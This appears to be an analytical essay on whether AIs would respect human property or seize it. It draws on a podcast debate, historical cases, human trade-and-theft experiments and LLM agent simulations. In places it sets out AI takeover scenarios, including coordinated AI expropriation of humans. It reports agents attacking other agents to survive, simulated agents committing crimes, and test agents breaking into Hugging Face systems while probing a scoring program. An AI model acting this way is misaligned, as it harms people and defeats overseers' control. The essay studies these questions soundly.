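Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then fear being next. People would work and invest less, so there would be less to buy even for those whose property was safe.

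Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918–21 that nationalised industry, banned private trade and requisitioned food. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain all of the decline. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, so we can learn little from this about what would happen if AIs took property from people who no longer produced anything.

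The strength of the argument depends on how much an AI would fear being expropriated next. Suppose a hundred AIs own 1 unit of energy each and people own 10 units in total. If the AIs seized people's energy and divided it equally, each would gain a tenth of a unit. An AI that cared only about its average wealth should refuse to take part if doing so would add more than about 9 percentage points to its chance of losing everything later. If people owned only 1 unit, an added risk of about 1 percentage point would be enough.

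The stronger party's wealth matters here, unlike in the earlier comparison between trade and seizure, because the AI would be risking its own property to gain a share of people's property. If people owned a very small share of the world, even a slight fear of setting a precedent could protect them.

But if the others go ahead, an AI can't prevent the precedent by refusing to take part. It would face the same risk without getting a share. Each AI therefore has reason to respect people's property if it expects most of the others to do so, and to join in taking it if it doesn't. Assadi accepts that property rests on such expectations. He describes it as a focal point, a solution that everyone settles on because they expect everyone else to.

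He also argues that AIs wouldn't need human instincts to respect property, since hunter-gatherers have the same instincts as other people but often require a successful hunter to share his kill. But the example also shows that a group can settle on a rule under which its most productive members don't keep what they produce. AIs might need some shared rule about property without needing the present one.

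### Laws that leave people out

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that such a rule could protect only AIs. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without pretending that most of the Earth belonged to humans who couldn't defend it. The page points out that people never recognised the property rights of dodos, and until relatively recently often ignored those of people from other cultures.

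It also asks readers to imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the important decisions. Nobody could predict when the human residents would overturn these laws, but it would be surprising if they lasted.

Assadi agrees with Grace that people don't trade with animals because they can't communicate with them. He prefers to compare humans to an ice cream seller on a beach, who knows nothing about Amazon's software or corporate structure but doesn't fear that Amazon will take the ice cream. But the seller is safe largely because the state is stronger than Amazon and treats both as owners. If AIs ran the courts and the police, people would need some other reason to expect the same treatment.

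The Cherokee understood property law and used it. They had farms, a written constitution and lawyers who argued their case before the United States Supreme Court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it, and the state gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery.

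White landowners showed little sign of concluding that their own property was now at risk, and they kept buying land and planting cotton. The law distinguished citizens from Native Americans, and citizens could expect that distinction to keep protecting them. AIs might be as confident in a distinction between themselves and humans, in which case the added risk in the example above would be close to zero.

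### Who will be weak next

Assadi replies that AIs could not be so sure of staying protected. He imagines weak, middling and strong AIs. The weak ones are still useful when people no longer are, but can expect newer systems to replace them. If AIs established that the strong could take from anyone who had stopped being useful, the weak AIs would eventually lose their savings too.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, suggested that AIs could draw the line between those who produce something and those who don't. Under that rule, a weak AI would be safe as long as it worked. Assadi answered that this wouldn't reassure an AI that expected to become obsolete, just as it wouldn't reassure a person planning to retire. His reply is good if AIs keep their savings after they stop working and care what happens to those savings. An AI that upgraded itself indefinitely, or didn't mind a successor inheriting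 everything, would have less to fear.

Even AIs that expected to remain the best might depend on others that didn't. Filan imagined the best AIs doing 60 per cent of all work and weaker ones doing the rest. If the best AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan objected that the best AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, since a computer is easier to ruin than land. Neither knew how well future AIs would protect their hardware.

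Filan also objected that most people he knows in AI safety still eat meat, even though people who expect AI to surpass humans have a reason to treat weaker creatures well, to set a better example. Assadi said that few people have considered this reason, whereas AIs would know from the start that stronger AIs were coming. That doesn't explain why most people who have considered it still eat meat. They may doubt that a future AI will care whether they ate meat, but AIs could likewise doubt that stronger AIs will care whether they robbed humans.

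### The cost of redrawing the boundary

A new boundary would also have to be worth the disruption. Assadi expects AIs to enter the economy gradually, because they are already far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others. They would work alongside people and own shares in the same businesses. Taking only the human share would then mean undoing contracts and loans in which AIs had a stake, and deciding how to classify companies owned by both. A copy of a human mind running on a computer would also be hard to classify.

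These complications would make a seizure harder, but they might not prevent it. A company's share register already lists its owners, so cancelling people's shares could be fairly simple. Governments have frozen or confiscated the assets of enemy nationals in wartime without abolishing everyone else's property. AIs that wanted land or energy could also take them while leaving the rest of the financial system alone.

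Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI quickly becomes strong enough to manage without the existing economy. This could happen, for example, if AI improved its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. In January 2026 he gave this a 5 to 10 per cent chance, but called the underlying estimates extremely noisy.

He also accepts that AIs wouldn't need the present system if they could coordinate perfectly. The *If Anyone Builds It* page suggests that they might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. Assadi thinks these methods would help but could still fail, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and one party could hide a flaw in the AI they were building together. He argues that as long as AIs have to judge each other partly by past behaviour, they have reason to avoid looking like thieves.

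### Reputation

Whether an AI that robs people gets a reputation as a thief depends on who is judging it. The *If Anyone Builds It* page compares such an AI to a farmer who takes eggs from his hens. The farmer's neighbours don't conclude that he will rob them, because they don't think the eggs belong to the hens. Similarly, an AI could take whatever it liked from humans and still have an excellent reputation among other AIs.

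Observers who expect similar treatment are the most likely to draw a different conclusion. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee harmed the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers and the wars with them became worse. He doesn't estimate the size of the harm, but it was evidently not enough to stop the policy, since the government continued to take land for decades.

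If an ASI robbed one country, the others would see what it had done and could refuse to sell it chips or electricity, or could attack its data centres. This would matter to an ASI that still needed their cooperation. But if it took everything from everyone at once, no people would be able to respond. An ASI strong enough to do that would have to worry only about other AIs, and its reputation with them would suffer only if they regarded taking people's property as theft.

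## Experiments in which participants can trade or steal

Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, in which the strong take whatever they like, is a theoretical model. Economists have also run experiments in which people can trade or steal and nobody punishes theft, and researchers have recently built similar simulations for AI systems. People in these experiments often move from theft to trade, but usually when they are about equally able to rob each other. The AI simulations are small, and most don't let the AI systems choose between trading and stealing.

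### Theft between equals

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, set up an economy in which participants made goods on a computer and could earn more by specialising and exchanging than by working alone. They could also take each other's goods, and theft used up no resources. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a demonstration of the experiment in which students boldly took each other's goods while scolding one another in a chat room. As in the jungle model, no outside authority punished thieves, but victims could steal their goods back.

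Some groups came to respect property anyway. Kimbrough and colleagues found that this happened when participants organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded each other that everyone would benefit from avoiding theft, and showed through their actions that they meant to cooperate. The researchers conclude, as David Hume did in 1740, that property is a convention. In some sessions participants could also choose private means of protection, but on average these made outcomes worse, possibly because guarding goods takes effort that could have gone into making them.

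*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* uses the same kind of economy. It first tried to predict people's behaviour with simple software agents that returned favours and kept adjusting their behaviour to raise their earnings. These agents had matched human behaviour when property was secure, but they failed to predict what people would do when theft was free. In five of six sessions, participants invented "mutual taking", in which two people exchange goods by each taking from the other. This gradually crowded out ordinary theft. Once the software agents had the same option, they used it too and matched people's behaviour again. A simulation can therefore go wrong because its designers left out an action that would have changed the result.

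People can also discover trade on their own. In an experiment reported in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), participants could give resources away, try to take them from others, or resist such attempts. Resistance left both sides worse off. Many participants began by taking but over time moved to giving resources to each other, although the instructions hadn't suggested it. Their supplies rose and fell at different times, so someone with plenty could help a partner who was short and expect help later. An ASI with a large and steady supply of energy would not need people for this kind of insurance.

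Early theft can make later trade harder. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, divided participants among three villages that had to trade with each other to get a good available only abroad. Participants who started with unenforced property rights were less able to form the personal relationships that supported specialisation, and so took less advantage of long-distance trade. If this applies outside the laboratory, people and AIs that began by taking from each other might not reach a peaceful arrangement even when both would gain from it.

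In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson gave participants a commodity they could use to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Letting participants form groups and pool resources did not increase cooperation, and it may have made conflict more likely. In the trading economy, by contrast, property took hold in groups that had organised themselves. A likely explanation for the difference is that a group with little to gain from trade can use its combined strength for plunder.

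Binding promises were more effective in Bruner and Boyce (2013), *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights*, another experiment without a government. Participants contributed nothing to the security of property unless they could commit themselves in advance. When they could, they contributed less than theory predicted, but they fought less and produced more. This supports Fearon's view that a commitment problem can prevent peace that everyone would prefer. Larger groups had more conflict and less production, even though average contributions stayed about the same, which is a bad sign for agreements among many AIs and many people.

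Participants also bring habits from outside the laboratory. *Security of Property as a Public Good* (2012) compares people in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. Those from countries with more trust, or where people felt safer, were more likely to refrain from theft at first and put more resources into production. The payoffs alone can't explain their restraint, since people facing the same choices behaved differently. An AI might have different habits, or none that favour property.

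In the trading economy, a thief could take what others had made but could not take over their production. A victim who stopped working left less to steal, just as people who stop mining leave less zinc for Thompson's ASI. To test whether people would still trade when they could seize the equivalent of the mine, an experimenter would have to let one participant take another's means of production and run them at least as well as the owner did.

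### When one side starts with more

An unequal contest is closer to what people would face with an ASI. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 participants that tested Hirshleifer's model of two sides fighting over what they jointly produce.

Their later chapter, *The Paradox of Power* (2008), explains that poorer contenders often improve their relative position because they have more reason to fight and put a larger share of their resources into it. The richer side improves its relative position only when extra fighting effort is decisive enough. In the earlier example, where *m*, the decisiveness of effort, was 1, sides that started with 150 and 50 units ended up equal. If *m* were 4, they would end up with about 64 and 17, so the ratio between them would rise from 3 to more than 3.5.

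This is a reason not to assume that the richer side always takes everything. But in the model, a unit of fighting effort is equally effective on both sides, whereas an ASI could be both richer and far better at fighting. The two sides also have no separate goods to exchange, so the experiments don't show whether a stronger party would trade instead of stealing.

### Societies of AI agents

The participants in the newest simulations are large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text. Each model acts as an agent, repeatedly receiving a description of its situation and choosing an action. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that economic simulations remain small and heavily restricted, often with only two agents in a market and fixed rules for how they interact.

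Emergence AI, an American company, ran a larger experiment in 2026 with five simulated worlds of ten agents each. According to Euronews (2026), the agents had to earn energy, and some broke the rules, which forbade stealing, arson, violence, deception and hoarding. *Emergence World* (2026), a paper about the platform, adds that agents could vote to redistribute credits or delete one another, so a majority could also expropriate others within the rules.

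Results varied widely between models. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes in 15 days, while those running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept order and all survived (Fortune, 2026). xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 crimes, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini agents committed only two, but they did so little to stay alive that all ten died within a week.

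GPT-5-mini's low crime count is therefore not evidence that its agents preferred trade. The totals also combine theft with other offences. Because agents knew that theft was against the rules, the experiment tested obedience as well as economic choice. It included only one world for each model and one mixed world, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran a more controlled experiment in which agents could give or lend energy but could not steal it. The 24 worlds each had six GPT or DeepSeek agents, which started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day plus a little for each call to the model. Three tasks a day yielded 14, 22 and 34 units. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, agents made 86 transfers totalling about 135 units, although two worlds had none. They also made loans and traded votes for access to work.

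The closest thing to taking from others in these worlds was the use of political power. In half of the 12 worlds, agents elected a leader who assigned the work. In the other half, the leader had no such power and the system assigned the work at random. Leaders who controlled the work gave themselves more of it, and inequality increased. But the work went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest periods an agent went without it were shorter.

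In Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), *The Energy Society*, five agents running on small models could do jobs, donate energy or idle for up to 30 rounds. Answering a job's question correctly earned 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on its difficulty, while idling used 10 units plus whatever the agent used in deciding. One version added sabotage, which required little energy. Agents rarely chose it, even when instructed to maximise their own energy, although some gave others self-serving advice. This is mildly reassuring, but a selfish agent had less reason to sabotage than it would have had to steal, because sabotage interfered destructively with others without taking their energy.

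An earlier simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), did let agents choose each day among farming, trade and conflict to obtain food and land. The agents, whose main motive was survival, began by fighting and later accepted a ruler who kept the peace, much as in Thomas Hobbes's account of how states arise. The result is hard to interpret because a language model has probably learned from many discussions of Hobbes, so the agents might have followed a familiar story rather than worked out that peace was better for them.

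### Whether agents respond to the cost of theft

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave eight models the option to kill another agent for its energy. In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. Staying still used 1 unit per step, so an agent that killed the other and took its energy could live about twice as long. The agents could also share energy, but they had nothing to trade because energy was the only good.

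The instructions did not give agents a goal or tell them to survive. The researchers then repeated the trials with one extra sentence telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The reported percentages and standard deviations imply six trials for each model and version.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" version | Trials with sharing, "game" version |
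|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o attacked in one trial instead of five when the extra sentence was included, although the energy at stake was the same. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, which a game did not trigger. But the model could also have changed its behaviour because it was continuing the kind of story its instructions suggested. The change could also be due to chance, since a difference this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, one passage in the article contradicts the table about the direction of the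 effect.

The researchers think the models learned survival habits from human writing, which is full of reasoning about danger and scarcity. They found that replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference in preliminary tests, so the agents were probably not just reacting to the word "kill". A shortage of energy may have mattered too, because GPT-4o attacked only occasionally in a longer simulation where agents could gather energy. Their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive has less support, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent trials.

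There is better evidence that agents respond to consequences when they give. Zhang and Shang removed an instruction to survive from some worlds and political terms from others, and agents still helped each other and competed for control of the work. When they made energy purely symbolic, so that running out no longer mattered, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched worlds. The agents seem to have responded to what energy did, not just to how the instructions described it.

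None of these simulations varied how much a thief would lose while keeping everything else the same. In the energy example, an agent that cared only about its own score would switch from seizure to trade once seizure wasted nearly all of the weak party's energy. Researchers could give agents this choice, vary the losses between trials, and see whether the agents switch near that point. An agent that stole at every level of loss, or never stole, would be following a habit or a rule instead of comparing payoffs. Rewording the instructions without changing the numbers would show how much an agent's behaviour depended on familiar language.

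### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models were undergoing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they communicated through unauthorised channels and gained access to third-party systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. We cannot infer from the incident whether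 the agents would have chosen theft over trade, because there is no evidence that they could have bought what they wanted.
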